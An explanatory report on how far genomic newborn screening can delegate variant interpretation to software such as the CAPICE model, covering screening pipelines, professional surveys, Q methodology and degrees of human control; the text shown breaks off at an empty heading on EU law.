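# Clinician oversight of AI interpretation in genomic newborn screening

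## How newborns are screened by genome sequencing and where machine learning enters

Genomic newborn screening sequences the DNA of apparently healthy newborns to look for a fixed list of treatable genetic conditions. Research programmes in England, the United States, Australia and parts of Europe are testing it alongside the blood test already given to newborns in many countries. Sequencing produces far more data than a laboratory can review by hand for every baby, so software analyses the data first, and laboratory scientists and doctors examine what it picks out. How much of the analysis people can leave to software depends on what the software does at each step.

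In the existing test, a health worker pricks the baby's heel and collects a few drops of blood on a filter card. A laboratory then measures substances in the dried blood whose levels change in particular diseases. A baby with phenylketonuria, for example, has too much of the amino acid phenylalanine in the blood. Heel-prick programmes test about 40 million babies a year and find a problem in about 40,000, according to *Should every baby's DNA be sequenced?*, a June 2026 overview in the Hindustan Times. Even the broadest programmes, such as Italy's, cover only about 50 diseases.

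The heel prick misses very few of the babies it is meant to find. *AI-Inclusivity in Healthcare* (Maheshwari, Jedan and colleagues, 2024) cites two known missed cases among 168,683 Dutch newborns screened in 2020. But *Future of Dutch NGS-Based Newborn Screening* (Kiewiet, Westra and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 43% of the Dutch programme's positive results in 2021 were correct, partly because the mother's diet, medication and metabolism can shift the baby's values. Each new disease also needs its own test, and the screening cannot detect diseases that leave no measurable trace in the blood.

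Sequencing avoids both of these last obstacles because a laboratory can add a disease by adding its gene to a list. But the older test is still needed. In *Newborn Screening in the United States* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect biochemical tests to remain the first step for diseases such as maple syrup urine disease until sequencing is as fast and as predictive. Some conditions, such as congenital hypothyroidism, also have cases with no known genetic cause.

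### From a blood spot to a list of variants

Kiewiet and colleagues tested the whole process, from filter card to interpreted result, on dried blood spots from 50 patients with a confirmed inherited metabolic disease and 50 people without one. Extraction yielded an average of about 700 nanograms of DNA per sample. Three of the 100 samples, all from old archived cards, failed before sequencing. The team then compared sequencing a chosen panel of genes, the exome (the parts of all genes that code for protein) and the whole genome.

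Most sequencing machines read DNA in fragments of about 150 letters. Software aligns the fragments with a reference genome and lists the places where the baby's DNA differs from it. These differences are called variants, and finding them is called variant calling. Every healthy baby has thousands of variants, most of them harmless.

Variant-calling software identifies most single-letter changes correctly, but the National Academies describe significant limitations for deletions, duplications and insertions between 10 and 500,000 letters long, and for repetitive stretches of the genome. A variant that the software fails to call never reaches a reviewer (the laboratory scientist or geneticist who examines flagged variants), so later review cannot recover it.

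The next step is to restrict the analysis to a list of genes. Kiewiet and colleagues used 100 genes for 95 metabolic disorders. In England, the Generation Study, run by Genomics England with the National Health Service (NHS), keeps its list in a database called PanelApp. The study analyzes only genes rated "Green", according to Genomics England's *Newborns gene panel*. A restricted list also keeps adult-onset risks, such as Huntington disease, out of the results.

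### Variant classes and inheritance

Geneticists sort variants into five classes under guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. Screening programmes usually report only pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants, the two classes that count as disease-causing. A variant is of uncertain significance when there is too little evidence to call it harmful or harmless. Thousands of variants fall into this class, and the National Academies warn that reporting them freely could overwhelm families and clinics with false positives.

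Not everyone with a pathogenic, or disease-causing, variant develops the disease. The share who do is called penetrance, and researchers tend to overestimate it when they start with patients and then look at their genes. Early studies put the penetrance of variants in *RB1*, the gene linked to the eye cancer retinoblastoma, above 90%. A more recent analysis of large health databases, described in the Hindustan Times, found that fewer than a third of adults with risky *RB1* variants had ever had the cancer.

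The number of altered copies matters too. A child inherits one copy of most genes from each parent. One altered copy is enough to cause a dominant condition, while a recessive condition requires harmful variants in both copies, which may be the same or different. A child with only one harmful variant for a recessive condition is a carrier and usually stays healthy. But boys have a single X chromosome, so one harmful variant on it can be enough to cause a recessive condition.

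Carriers are common. Kiewiet and colleagues found 28 in their 100 samples. Carriers also account for some of the heel prick's false alarms. *Improving newborn screening accuracy through genome sequencing, targeted metabolomics, and machine learning* (2025) covers 119 Californian babies with positive heel-prick results. Fifteen of the 29 babies with false alarms for VLCADD, a disorder of fat metabolism, were carriers.

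### Filtering, review and confirmation

Once the gene list is set, software filters the variants. The strict filter used by Kiewiet and colleagues kept a variant if a database listed it as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, if it was likely to cut the protein short, or if it lay within three letters of a splice site, where the cell joins the coding parts of a gene. The filter dropped any variant with a population frequency of 1% or more.

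To estimate how many false alarms such a filter would raise, the team ran it on existing exome data from 4,833 presumably healthy adults. It found no pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 3,730 of them, and a single such variant in a recessive gene in another 1,073. The remaining 30 had variants that fitted the inheritance pattern of a disease. Reviewers excluded 27 of those 30 (90%), for reasons that included sequencing artefacts and single changes that the software had counted as two. The three people they kept all had variants that mostly cause mild disease or none.

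The same filter did worse on the patients. With the gene panel, it found 33 and missed 11. The team then loosened it to let through a variant of uncertain significance if it accompanied a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in the same recessive gene. The looser filter found 40 patients and missed four, but it also flagged 18 more of the healthy adults, four of whom were still flagged after review. Any programme that sets such a filter has to choose between missing more babies and doing more review, and the software cannot make that choice.

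In the Generation Study, the filter also determines which babies' variants a person reviews. Genomics England's *Bioinformatics Pipeline Overview* describes cases with poor data, cases that can receive a report of "no suspected findings", and cases with a prioritised variant, which must go to an NHS clinical scientist. An automatic clearance is a low-chance result that software assigns without a person looking at the baby's variants. *Assessment of the variant prioritisation strategy for genomic newborn screening* (2025) estimates, from 34,410 samples not enriched for rare disease, that 3–5% of babies will need manual review and fewer than 1% will go on to confirmatory testing. In 546 samples from people with a known genetic diagnosis, the software flagged a variant in about 80%, so about 20% would not have reached a reviewer.

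When a case is flagged, the reviewer classifies each variant and checks whether it meets the programme's criteria for reporting. Difficult variants may go to a multidisciplinary team of laboratory and clinical specialists. An authorised professional then signs off the result, which means taking responsibility for it and releasing it.

A high-chance result leads to a referral and is not yet a diagnosis. According to Genomics England, the result in England leads to contact with the family and further investigations, including a repeat test in an NHS laboratory to confirm the genetic finding. Laboratories often have to confirm deletions and duplications, in particular, by a second method. The National Academies point out that the dried blood spot may not hold enough DNA for this, in which case the family has to give another sample.

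### Three kinds of automation

People often call all the software along this route AI, although it works in quite different ways and fails in different ways.

Much of the variant filtering uses fixed rules that people wrote, as the Generation Study's filter does. Genomics England's *Variant prioritisation overview* lists the filter's sources: databases of earlier classifications, an internal list of variants to include, a check for variants that would disable the protein, and a dedicated tool for *SMN1*, the gene behind spinal muscular atrophy. Further rules remove probable artefacts, unreliable database entries and variants with known low penetrance, then check whether the remaining variants fit the gene's mode of inheritance. The listed sources do not include a general pathogenicity score. When such a filter makes a mistake, a scientist can find the rule responsible and change it.

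Rules of this sort pick up variants that have already been classified and variants that clearly break a protein. They can miss a new variant that swaps one amino acid in the protein for another, which may be just as harmful. They probably miss more harmful variants in some families than in others, because the databases over-represent people of European ancestry. The National Academies warn that a filter for known pathogenic variants may under-report disease in people of other ancestries.

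Trained models address this gap. An algorithm derives their rules from thousands of variants that people have already classified, and the model then gives a pathogenicity score to variants that were not in its training data. Machine learning can also be applied to biochemical data. In the Californian study, a classifier trained on metabolite measurements identified all 35 babies who had the disease, while sequencing found two reportable variants in only 31 of them. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to consider uses of machine learning in screening beyond DNA analysis.

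Language models trained on text, the technology behind ChatGPT, can search the medical literature for reports on a variant and summarise them for the reviewer. The summaries include references, so the reviewer can check them against the papers, but they may misreport a paper or leave one out. *Language modelling techniques for analysing the impact of human genetic variation* (Hegde, Nebel and Rahman, 2025) reviews models that use the same architecture but learn from DNA, RNA and protein sequences instead of articles. These are also called language models, but they predict the effects of variants, so for oversight they belong with the scoring models.

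### How CAPICE works

CAPICE, from the University Medical Center Groningen, is a model that Maheshwari and colleagues discuss as a candidate for Dutch newborn screening. Li, van der Velde and colleagues (*CAPICE*, 2020) trained it on 334,601 variants, of which 40,681 were labelled pathogenic and the rest neutral. The labels came from ClinVar (a public archive of classified variants), Dutch diagnostic laboratories that share their classifications, and earlier research. Less certain labels were given a weight of 0.8 in training, and the others a weight of 1.

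The model receives 92 features for each variant, including its likely effect on the protein and how little that position in the genome has changed over evolution. These features do not include the patient's symptoms or family history.

The model itself is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sends a variant through a series of yes-or-no splits on its features and ends in a number. Training adds one tree at a time, and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave. CAPICE has 422 trees, each up to 15 splits deep, and each contributes a tenth of its number to the total. In the standard form of the method, with $h_m(x)$ as the number from tree $m$ for variant $x$, the score is

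$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}},\qquad F(x)=0.1\sum_{m=1}^{422}h_m(x)$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that a variant is more likely to be pathogenic. Users choose the threshold. Li and colleagues set theirs at 0.02, aiming to catch about 95% of pathogenic variants. On a test set of 10,842 variants, half of them pathogenic, that threshold caught 95% of the pathogenic variants but also flagged 50% of the neutral ones as pathogenic. CADD, an older and widely used score, caught 94% of the pathogenic variants and wrongly flagged 85% of the neutral ones.

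The team also tried CAPICE on 54 patients whom the hospital had already diagnosed. CAPICE ranked the variant responsible in the top 1% of the patient's variants in 83% of cases, compared with 60% for CADD. Such a ranking helps a doctor narrow down a long list of candidate variants when diagnosing a sick child.

Screening is harder than diagnosis because almost every baby is healthy. If one in 1,000 of the variants that reach the model were pathogenic, then at the error rates of the 2020 test, about 500 harmless variants would score above the threshold for each harmful one. The true ratio would depend on the filters applied before the model, and the test set was deliberately difficult, but good results in diagnosis do not guarantee good results in screening. When Maheshwari and colleagues wrote in 2024, laboratories used models like CAPICE only for diagnosis, where a variant is more likely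 to be pathogenic to begin with, and there was not yet evidence on how reliable they would be in screening.

Since 2020, the model's developers have retrained it and built it into a larger pipeline, VIP, which Maassen, Johansson and colleagues describe in the 2024 preprint *MOLGENIS VIP*. The retrained version reaches the same 95% with a threshold of 0.5. A variant with a score of 0.3 would therefore count as suspect under the 2020 threshold but not under the new one, so a reviewer cannot interpret a score without knowing the model version.

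The model has a limited role in VIP. According to *An exploratory study combining Virtual Reality and Semantic Web* (2025), which uses VIP as a test case, the pipeline first looks for variants that databases already classify, then filters for rare ones, and uses machine learning only if those steps are inconclusive. An expert then reviews the resulting report. VIP processed the gene-panel data of Kiewiet and colleagues, but the filter rules in their paper contain no pathogenicity score.

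Development of CAPICE seems to have slowed. The newest release on the *capice* page of the software index piwheels is version 5.1.2, from February 2024. Its output has a column for a suggested class, but the column currently returns only "VUS" (variant of uncertain significance), and MOLGENIS's *CAPICE* page labels it as work in progress. The software can show which features matter most to the model as a whole, but this does not tell a reviewer why a particular variant scored high. Maheshwari and colleagues list this opacity as one obstacle to laboratory staff trusting the tool. A newer Groningen model, DAVE, uses 12 physical and chemical features of the protein and shows how much each one contributed to a given prediction, but MOLGENIS notes that the paper on it is still awaiting peer review. VIP's page still names CAPICE as its predictor and presents the pipeline as a tool for rare disease,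 without mentioning newborn screening.

### The main programmes in late 2026

The National Academies concluded in 2025 that genomic sequencing was not ready for large-scale use in public screening programmes, except in research with parental consent. The main programmes are all research studies. Of these, the Generation Study has the largest target, 100,000 babies. Its first published list had 223 conditions and around 500 genes, according to BioNews' *Rare conditions included in Genomics England's world-leading study*. Recruitment began in spring 2024, and Gene People's *The Generation Study* gives March 2027 as the expected end.

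GUARDIAN, a study in New York, has a main panel of 327 early-onset conditions with interventions that prevent or lessen symptoms. A second panel covers 142 conditions involving epilepsy, in which medicines control the epilepsy but only partly treat the underlying disease. The study has enrolled 30,000 newborns, according to an October 2026 release from GeneDx, which works on the study's sequencing and interpretation and so has a commercial interest in its success. BabyScreen+, in the Australian state of Victoria, screened 605 genes in 1,000 newborns.

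The US National Institutes of Health funds BRIDGES-NBS, which is only now starting. GeneDx, also a partner in this project, says enrolment will begin in October 2026 with a panel of 746 genes for 777 conditions treatable in the first year of life. It says the project will expand across eight states and territories within their existing screening programmes.

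## What professionals say they require before AI is used

Researchers have asked parents and professionals many questions about genomic newborn screening, but very few about the software that interprets the data. In *Who and how we engage*, Phillips, Lyle and colleagues (2026) mapped 41 studies of attitudes to this screening, found through a search in June 2024. Thirty-one dealt with whether people find the screening acceptable and 26 with which conditions to include, but only 13 with whether health systems are ready for it. AI is not among the seven themes they counted. They also report that more than thirty pilot studies have started worldwide, enrolling over 352,000 babies.

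Soriano Longarón, Johansson and colleagues (2025), in *Professional perspectives towards implementing artificial intelligence in next generation sequencing–based newborn screening*, asked 30 people what they would require before AI interprets newborns' DNA. Berkstresser, Ledgister Hanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical genetics*, surveyed 215 genetics clinicians and students in the United States about AI in the clinic, but not about newborn screening. The other studies of professionals' views cover sequencing but not AI. They are still useful because many participants discussed how hard it is to interpret variants and who has the skills to do it.

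### Two priorities in the Dutch study

Soriano Longarón and colleagues start from the premise that laboratories will need AI to interpret so much data in so little time, and they asked what its responsible use requires. They used an online focus group to develop 40 statements about these requirements. Thirty participants then sorted the statements online by importance.

Soriano Longarón and colleagues found two perspectives. The first emphasised that professionals should keep control over the task the AI is used for. The second prioritised parental acceptance and high uptake, meaning that most parents accept the offer of screening. The researchers describe the overall attitude as optimistic and conclude that responsible use must take account of ethical, legal and societal requirements.

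The study's abstract summarises each perspective in a single sentence and does not give the participants' professions, the scores of individual statements or the points on which the two perspectives agreed. It is therefore unclear what "control" means. It could mean that a scientist examines every variant the software flags, that a scientist can only overrule the software when something looks wrong, or that the laboratory chooses the thresholds. In the Generation Study, scientists already control the flagged cases. If professionals also want control over the results for the remaining babies, someone would have to look at data that the software would otherwise clear.

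All 40 statements concerned requirements for using AI, so the sort could not show whether any of the 30 participants would rather not use AI at all.

The study comes from the University Medical Center Groningen (UMCG), which develops such software and is where CAPICE was developed. Soriano Longarón is a PhD student there. Her UMCG profile, *Sara Soriano Longarón*, places her project in a regional AI lab that works on responsible, "human-centric" AI in healthcare. Newborn screening is the lab's test case for genetic data, according to UMCG's *ELSA AI lab Northern Netherlands (ELSA-NN)*. Mirjam Plantinga, the study's last author, holds a view close to the first perspective. In an interview with the University of Groningen, she stressed that humans must remain in control of medical AI. This does not undermine the result, because the participants did the sorting themselves, but it is relevant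 because the research team developed the statements.

### How Q methodology groups people

The study used Q methodology, which compares each person's whole ranking of a set of statements with everyone else's to find people who rank them in similar ways. An ordinary survey counts the answers to each question separately.

Participants place the statements on a grid of scores, which ran from −6 to +6 in *Attitudes About Extremely Preterm Birth Among Obstetric and Neonatal Health Care Professionals*, an English study that used the method. The grid usually has a fixed number of places for each score, with few at the extremes and more near zero, so participants cannot rate everything as essential.

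The analysis then calculates the correlation between every pair of people. Everyone has used the same scores the same number of times, so all the sorts have the same mean and variance, and the ordinary correlation coefficient simplifies to

$$r=1-\frac{\sum d^2}{2Ns^2}$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two people's scores for a statement, $N$ is the number of statements and $s^2$ is the variance of the scores on the grid. Two identical sorts have no differences, so $r=1$. If one sort is the exact reverse of the other, $r=-1$.

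In an invented example, four professionals sort five requirements, and each professional uses the scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 once.

| Requirement | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dirk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specialist can overrule the software | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The software shows the reasons for a score | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Parents know that the laboratory uses AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uptake stays high | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
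| The software saves money | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The mean score is 0, and the variance is $(4+1+0+1+4)/5=2$. The bottom of the fraction is therefore $2\times5\times2=20$ for every pair. Anna and Ben differ by one point on two requirements, which gives

$$r_{\text{Anna, Ben}}=1-\frac{1+1+0+0+0}{20}=0.9$$

Anna and Carla differ by 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0 points:

$$r_{\text{Anna, Carla}}=1-\frac{9+1+1+9+0}{20}=0$$

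Carla and Dirk also have a correlation of 0.9, and the remaining pairs have correlations of 0 or 0.1. Anna and Ben form one group, and Carla and Dirk another.

Thirty people form 435 pairs, too many to group by eye, so researchers use factor analysis to reduce the table of correlations to a few factors, each of which amounts to a typical ranking. A person's loading on a factor is the correlation between their own sort and that typical ranking, and people with high loadings on the same factor share a viewpoint. The researchers then look for statements that distinguish one factor from the others, such as the one about overruling the software, and for consensus statements, which every group ranks alike. In this example, all four people put saving money last.

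Scores show how someone ranks the requirements against each other, so a requirement can score low and still matter to them. Anna gives high uptake a −1, but she may well think that screening would fail without it, because she ranks three other requirements higher and has to put something below zero. The same applies to the Dutch perspectives. Participants who put parental acceptance first may still want professionals to stay in control, and those who put control first may still care a great deal about uptake.

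The method can show that a viewpoint exists, but not how common it is. Researchers usually choose participants for the range of their views rather than at random. If three of Anna's colleagues joined the example and sorted the requirements as she did, her group would grow from two people to five, but the analysis would still produce the same two viewpoints. The precision of a loading depends mainly on the number of statements. With 40 statements, the correlation between two unrelated sorts has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.16. Thirty participants can therefore be enough to identify two perspectives, but not to show whether most professionals put control first.

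Q methodology is unlikely to capture every viewpoint, and some participants may not fit any factor, according to *Attitudes About Extremely Preterm Birth Among Obstetric and Neonatal Health Care Professionals*. A requirement that is missing from the set of statements also cannot appear in the results. *Stakeholder Views of the Proposed Introduction of Next Generation Sequencing*, an English Q study about sequencing in cystic fibrosis screening, drew its statements from focus groups and interviews with people who had experience of the condition or were carriers, and from a survey of professionals.

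### What US genetics clinicians want from AI

Berkstresser and colleagues asked fixed questions, so their survey gives percentages. They collected the data between October 2023 and June 2024 and published the results as a preprint. The respondents included 54 medical geneticists, 61 genetic counselling students and 83 genetic counsellors, who explain genetic risks and results to patients. The team recruited people who worked with patients or were training to do so. It did not seek out laboratory scientists, who review most of the flagged variants in a screening programme.

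The survey included 20 opinion statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". These are the shares of respondents, students included, who agreed or strongly agreed with some of them:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Clinical genetics professionals are overburdened | 94.6% |
| I am willing to delegate work to AI | 80.6% |
| AI provides reliable outputs | 70.9% |
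| I am comfortable using AI in my practice | 62.3% |
| AI is inappropriate as diagnostic support | 15.9% |
| I lack sufficient knowledge about AI in medical genetics | 83.4% |
| I need further regulation before I use AI | 81.9% |
| New AI applications need input from genetics professionals | 99.5% |

Most respondents were willing to use AI, but they wanted regulation, training and a say in how developers build it. None of the 20 statements covered who should make the final decision or which outputs a person should check. Almost all respondents wanted professional input into the development of AI applications, but this does not show that they want to review each result.

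The students were more willing than the practising clinicians to delegate work to AI (93% against 76%), but also more likely to want further regulation first (96% against 76%). At least in this group, wanting safeguards did not mean being reluctant to use the technology.

Genetic counsellors were more likely than medical geneticists to agree that AI provides reliable outputs (85% versus 52%). The statement did not specify a type of AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot and others of software that ranks variants. Berkstresser and colleagues acknowledge that people could interpret such broadly worded statements differently.

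The survey also tested whether clinicians knew that they were using AI. Before reading a short tutorial, 52% of the clinicians said they never used it in the clinic. The tutorial described six applications, including software that suggests a diagnosis from a patient's face and AI-generated results from genomic tests. Afterwards, 76% reported at least some use, and about 62% said they had used AI-generated genomic test results. Some may have been applying a broader definition of AI after the tutorial, and all the figures rely on memory. But many seem to have used AI without recognising it. This makes the demand for regulation before use harder to meet, and doctors who do not know that a trained model helped produce a result have no reason to question the model's part in it.

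### Doubts about interpreting variants in healthy babies

Dutch professionals have voiced more specific doubts, though about sequencing rather than AI. *A Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Integrating Genomic Sequencing into Newborn Screening* (Smits, Onstwedder and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people who work in newborn screening or clinical sequencing or who represent patients. Most were cautious about sequencing as the first test for every baby, mainly because it is hard to interpret a variant in a baby without symptoms. They pointed out that most genetic databases serve diagnosis, so they expected more uncertain and false-positive results in a healthy population. One participant said it is unclear who would contact the family if researchers reclassified a variant as pathogenic years after the screening.

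These doubts also apply to AI because trained models learn from the same kind of databases. A reviewer who checks a model's output against those databases may also repeat the databases' errors.

Participants stressed the importance of a biochemical test, which shows whether the baby has any measurable sign of the disease. Such a test is a useful check on the software because it does not depend on how the software or the reviewer interprets the DNA. But no such test exists for many of the diseases that only sequencing could add to the programme, so screening for them depends much more on interpreting the variant correctly.

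US screening officials took a similar view a decade earlier. For *Genomics and Newborn Screening* (2022), Goldenberg, Ponsaran and colleagues held 12 focus groups between 2014 and 2016 with more than 100 people from over 40 state programmes. Most preferred to add sequencing to the existing tests, at least at first, so that staff could learn gradually. Some recalled the arrival of tandem mass spectrometry, which measures many substances in one blood sample. One participant said programmes had "jumped the gun" then by adding conditions before they knew when to start treatment.

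*Towards responsible genome-wide screening*, which combines an ethical analysis with stakeholders' views on screening at various stages of life, also reports broad agreement on a cautious approach. But Smits and colleagues found that a few of their participants were not worried about interpretation and emphasised the appeal of a single test for everything.

The interviewees also disagreed about which errors to accept. Some would tolerate poorer performance for the diseases that the heel prick already covers if sequencing found more sick children overall, while others could not accept missing a child whom the current test would have found. Laboratories face this choice whenever they set a filter or a pathogenicity threshold. Even if professionals keep control of the software, which is a requirement in the first perspective in the Groningen study, they may not agree on how to set it.

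### Who has the skills and the staff

Professional control also requires people who can interpret variants, and the Dutch interviewees disagreed about where those people should work. The Netherlands has five newborn screening laboratories. One of them, the national reference laboratory, is part of the public health institute RIVM; it checks quality and makes sure all five work the same way. Some participants wanted this laboratory to build up its knowledge of genetics and sequencing. Others wanted to move the sequencing to specialised clinical genetics laboratories, which already have the expertise.

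Supporters of the move cited the Dutch prenatal test that analyses fetal DNA in the mother's blood. Three clinical genetics laboratories at academic centres run that test, whereas clinical chemistry laboratories and the reference laboratory ran the older prenatal test. A laboratory geneticist told the interviewers it would be a shame "if our expertise on variant interpretation was not used".

Smits and colleagues could not link either position to a particular professional group, though they suspect that people argued from their own experience. Researchers affiliated with the RIVM carried out the analysis, so the dispute partly concerned their own institute's laboratory.

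The choice between a screening and a diagnostic laboratory affects how useful a human check is. Staff in a screening laboratory know how to process large numbers of samples on time, but may have little practice in classifying variants. Geneticists in a diagnostic laboratory have that practice, but mostly with patients who have symptoms. Either group would need some retraining to judge when software has misinterpreted a healthy baby's DNA.

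*Are We Ready for Newborn Genetic Screening?* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports on 258 questionnaires from staff at 43 screening centres in southeast China. Nearly all respondents (98%) considered genetic screening of newborns necessary, but 73% worried that they could not provide genetic counselling.

In Abu Dhabi, 41% of the professionals surveyed for *Healthcare professionals' perspectives on expanding newborn genomic screening* thought all newborns should have sequencing, and another 33% would limit it to babies with a positive biochemical result. Respondents asked for regulations, expert consensus and help interpreting reports. The Abu Dhabi paper cites an Australian interview study, *Key informant perspectives on implementing genomic newborn screening* (2024), which listed educating health professionals as the first step in implementation.

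The US officials in Goldenberg and colleagues' study were seriously concerned about budgets, but they worried even more about having enough staff for follow-up and counselling. One said that programmes did not have the "manpower" to inform doctors and counsel families. AI that speeds up variant interpretation would not solve that problem, and if it allowed programmes to screen for more conditions, they would have even more families to call.

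## Who makes the final decision

The final decision on a screening result involves classifying the variant, deciding whether the programme reports it, and signing off the result. Software can take over a little or most of this work, and laboratories with very different arrangements can all claim that a person makes the final decision.

### Four degrees of delegation

In its most limited role, software such as CAPICE only ranks the variants, and the reviewer classifies them on the evidence, including the score. The decision is fully the reviewer's as long as there is time to read far enough down the list. CAPICE ranked the causal variant in the top 1% for 83% of diagnosed patients. If a reviewer always stopped there, the ranking would act as a filter and hide the causal variant in the other 17%.

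At the next level of automation, the software proposes a class, such as "likely pathogenic", and a person makes the final decision by confirming or changing it. A laboratory can have the reviewer assemble the evidence before seeing the proposal, or it can show the proposal first and ask the reviewer to click to confirm it. A person confirms the class either way, but showing the proposal first probably leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output when other evidence contradicts it.

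Automatic clearance goes further by letting the software issue the low-chance results, so that people decide only the flagged cases. The Generation Study works this way, although it uses fixed rules rather than a trained model to clear babies. By the study's estimate, nobody makes an individual decision about the variants of at least 95 babies in 100. People made their decisions about those babies earlier, when they chose the gene list and wrote the rules. A scientist may still sign off the results, but is then vouching for the system rather than for a decision about each baby.

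At the highest degree, the software issues every result and people audit a sample afterwards. Maheshwari and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, with laboratory professionals limited to some level of oversight. An audit can lead the laboratory to correct or withdraw the software, but it will rarely help the baby who received the wrong result. Suppose the software misses one affected baby in every 10,000 it clears. The chance that a random audit of 1,000 cleared babies includes even one of the missed cases is

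$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.095$$

or about 10%. False alarms would come to light sooner, because every high-chance result leads to confirmatory testing. But that test would then be the first point at which a person looked critically at the result, and the family would already have had the phone call.

A single programme can give humans different degrees of control over different tasks. It might let software clear babies who have no rare variants in the listed genes, have it propose a class for variants already described in databases, and leave new variants entirely to a scientist. A promise of human control is therefore vague unless the programme specifies which task it covers.

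### AI as an extension of existing practice

Maheshwari and colleagues, ethicists and geneticists from Delft and Groningen, asked whether a variant-scoring tool like CAPICE would break with the practice that Dutch parents already trust. Laboratory professionals are the recognised experts in classifying variants, and their colleagues and institutions trust them to do it. The tool takes on part of that work, which departs from standard practice. But these professionals already use interpretation tools, and part of the process is already automated. They would still monitor the process and make the final decision. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore argue that only the type of automation changes, and that AI can count, "within certain bounds", as an extension of what laboratories do now.

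Maheshwari and colleagues rely on the same premise to address the opacity of CAPICE's scores. Laboratory staff would need skill, time and resources to find errors in the scores, which would reduce the labour savings that are a main reason for using the tool. Maheshwari and colleagues still think that professionals can have good enough grounds to trust the result if they keep discretion over how to use the score. Professionals can decide how much time to spend on a variant, whether to consult a colleague, whether to discard a negative result, and whether to treat the score as just one piece of evidence.

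Their first policy recommendation is therefore that medical institutions take a "conservative" approach and use AI to improve very specific, limited tasks under close expert supervision, so that professionals keep control of the task and final responsibility for it. The later Groningen study describes its control-first perspective in similar words. Mirjam Plantinga is an author of both papers, so the similar wording may indicate what the research team meant by "control".

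The argument works well for software that ranks variants, and fairly well for software that proposes their class. It is weaker as a defence of using AI in screening at all, because the practice it extends is mostly diagnostic. The Dutch programme relies mainly on biochemical tests, so interpreting variants would itself be new for most of its diseases. Mistakes also have different consequences. A sick child with a negative genetic test still has symptoms that give the doctor a reason to keep looking, but a healthy-looking baby with a wrong low-chance result does not.

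Maheshwari and colleagues seem aware that the argument has limits. They expect that future technology could change how much laboratory professionals are involved, and they warn in their conclusion that AI in screening may not be an appropriate extension of existing practice. They also think the tool should meet the same evidential standards as the human technicians whose work it shares.

### What a reviewer can still change

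Under automatic clearance, the reviewer's authority runs in one direction. A reviewer can turn a flagged case into a low-chance result, but cannot turn a clearance into a high-chance result, because nobody shows them the cleared baby. Let $s$ be the share of affected babies that the software flags, and $r$ the share of those flagged babies that the reviewer correctly keeps. The share of affected babies that reach confirmatory testing is then

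$$S=s\times r$$

Since $r$ cannot exceed 1, $S$ cannot exceed $s$. If the Generation Study's filter flagged 80% of affected newborns, about the share it flagged among diagnosed patients, a perfect reviewer would still find only 80% of them. A reviewer who wrongly dismissed one in 20 of the flagged affected babies would lower that to 76%.

Review is valuable for catching false positives. In the test on presumably healthy Dutch adults, reviewers rejected 27 of the 30 cases that the strict filter had flagged, which in a real programme would have spared 27 families a false alarm. Maheshwari and colleagues also rely partly on the discretion "to discard negative results", but that discretion exists only if someone sees those results.

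A reviewer with a restricted view may still have real authority. Many genetic laboratories deliberately restrict what their analysts see. The National Academies describe how a laboratory can prevent its analysts from seeing any gene outside its chosen list, and few people would say that the analysts have lost control as a result.

People choose a gene list openly, and anyone can read what it leaves out, but the harmful variants that a filter or score threshold drops are unknown until someone checks the cleared cases or a child falls ill. Professionals can keep real authority over clearance, but they have to exercise it on the system by setting the rules, seeing what the rules exclude, opening a cleared case when they have a reason to, and stopping the software when it goes wrong. An individual reviewer is unlikely to hold all of these powers, which belong to whoever runs the laboratory or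 the programme.

Even the laboratory may lack information about the algorithm if it buys the software. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that a company might withhold this information to protect its competitive position. They recommend open-source tools from public institutions, but concede that companies often have more resources and may build more accurate models. A laboratory could then have to choose between a more accurate model and one it can inspect.

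### The case for delegating more

According to the National Academies, public screening programmes that adopted sequencing would need interpretation that is rapid, automated, scalable, accurate and equitable, with "manual curation as needed". AI could do part of the work. Under this approach, human review of a baby's variants would be the exception.

Limiting manual review to flagged cases is hard to avoid at this scale. The Generation Study aims to screen 100,000 babies, so reviewing 3–5% of them means 3,000 to 5,000 cases. If each review took half an hour, a modest figure chosen for illustration, the flagged cases would take 1,500 to 2,500 hours and reviewing every baby would take 50,000. Few programmes could find enough geneticists for that, and the work would take time away from following up babies who are ill.

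Cost is another reason to automate interpretation. According to the National Academies, sequencing a genome now costs less than $1,000, while US newborn screening fees range from $30 to $258 in programmes that charge one. They expect automated interpretation to help lower the cost. They also suggest that states could share regional centres for sequencing and interpretation, which would make better use of scarce expertise without giving software any more decisions.

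A fixed version of a model also gives the same variant the same score every time, whereas two geneticists may classify it differently. But the model repeats its mistakes too, so one bad rule affects every baby who carries the variant.

More human review does not always reduce errors. The National Academies warn against having a person review every rare variant, because many variants that look rare in the main reference database are common in some part of the world. Reviewers would be more likely to misclassify them. Most of those errors would probably affect families whose ancestry is poorly represented in the databases.

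Newborn screening already clears babies by rule. For the heel prick, laboratories set a cut-off for each substance in advance, and a baby's result depends on which side of it the measurement falls. In this respect, automatic clearance extends existing screening practice more directly than a geneticist's review of each genome would. But a cut-off for phenylalanine is one number with an obvious meaning, and programmes have tested it on millions of babies, while a filter across hundreds of genes has not yet been tested on that scale.

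Delegating the decision to software is probably best justified disease by disease. The National Academies suggest that programmes could report some variants of uncertain significance if computer predictions passed a preset threshold, an inexpensive confirmatory test existed, and the disease was both treatable and dangerous to miss. Programmes would use the prediction score to select babies for the confirmatory test, which would check the prediction independently. For a disease with no such test, the laboratory has little besides the reviewer's judgement to catch a false positive, so it has more reason to have a person make the classification.

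### What EU law requires

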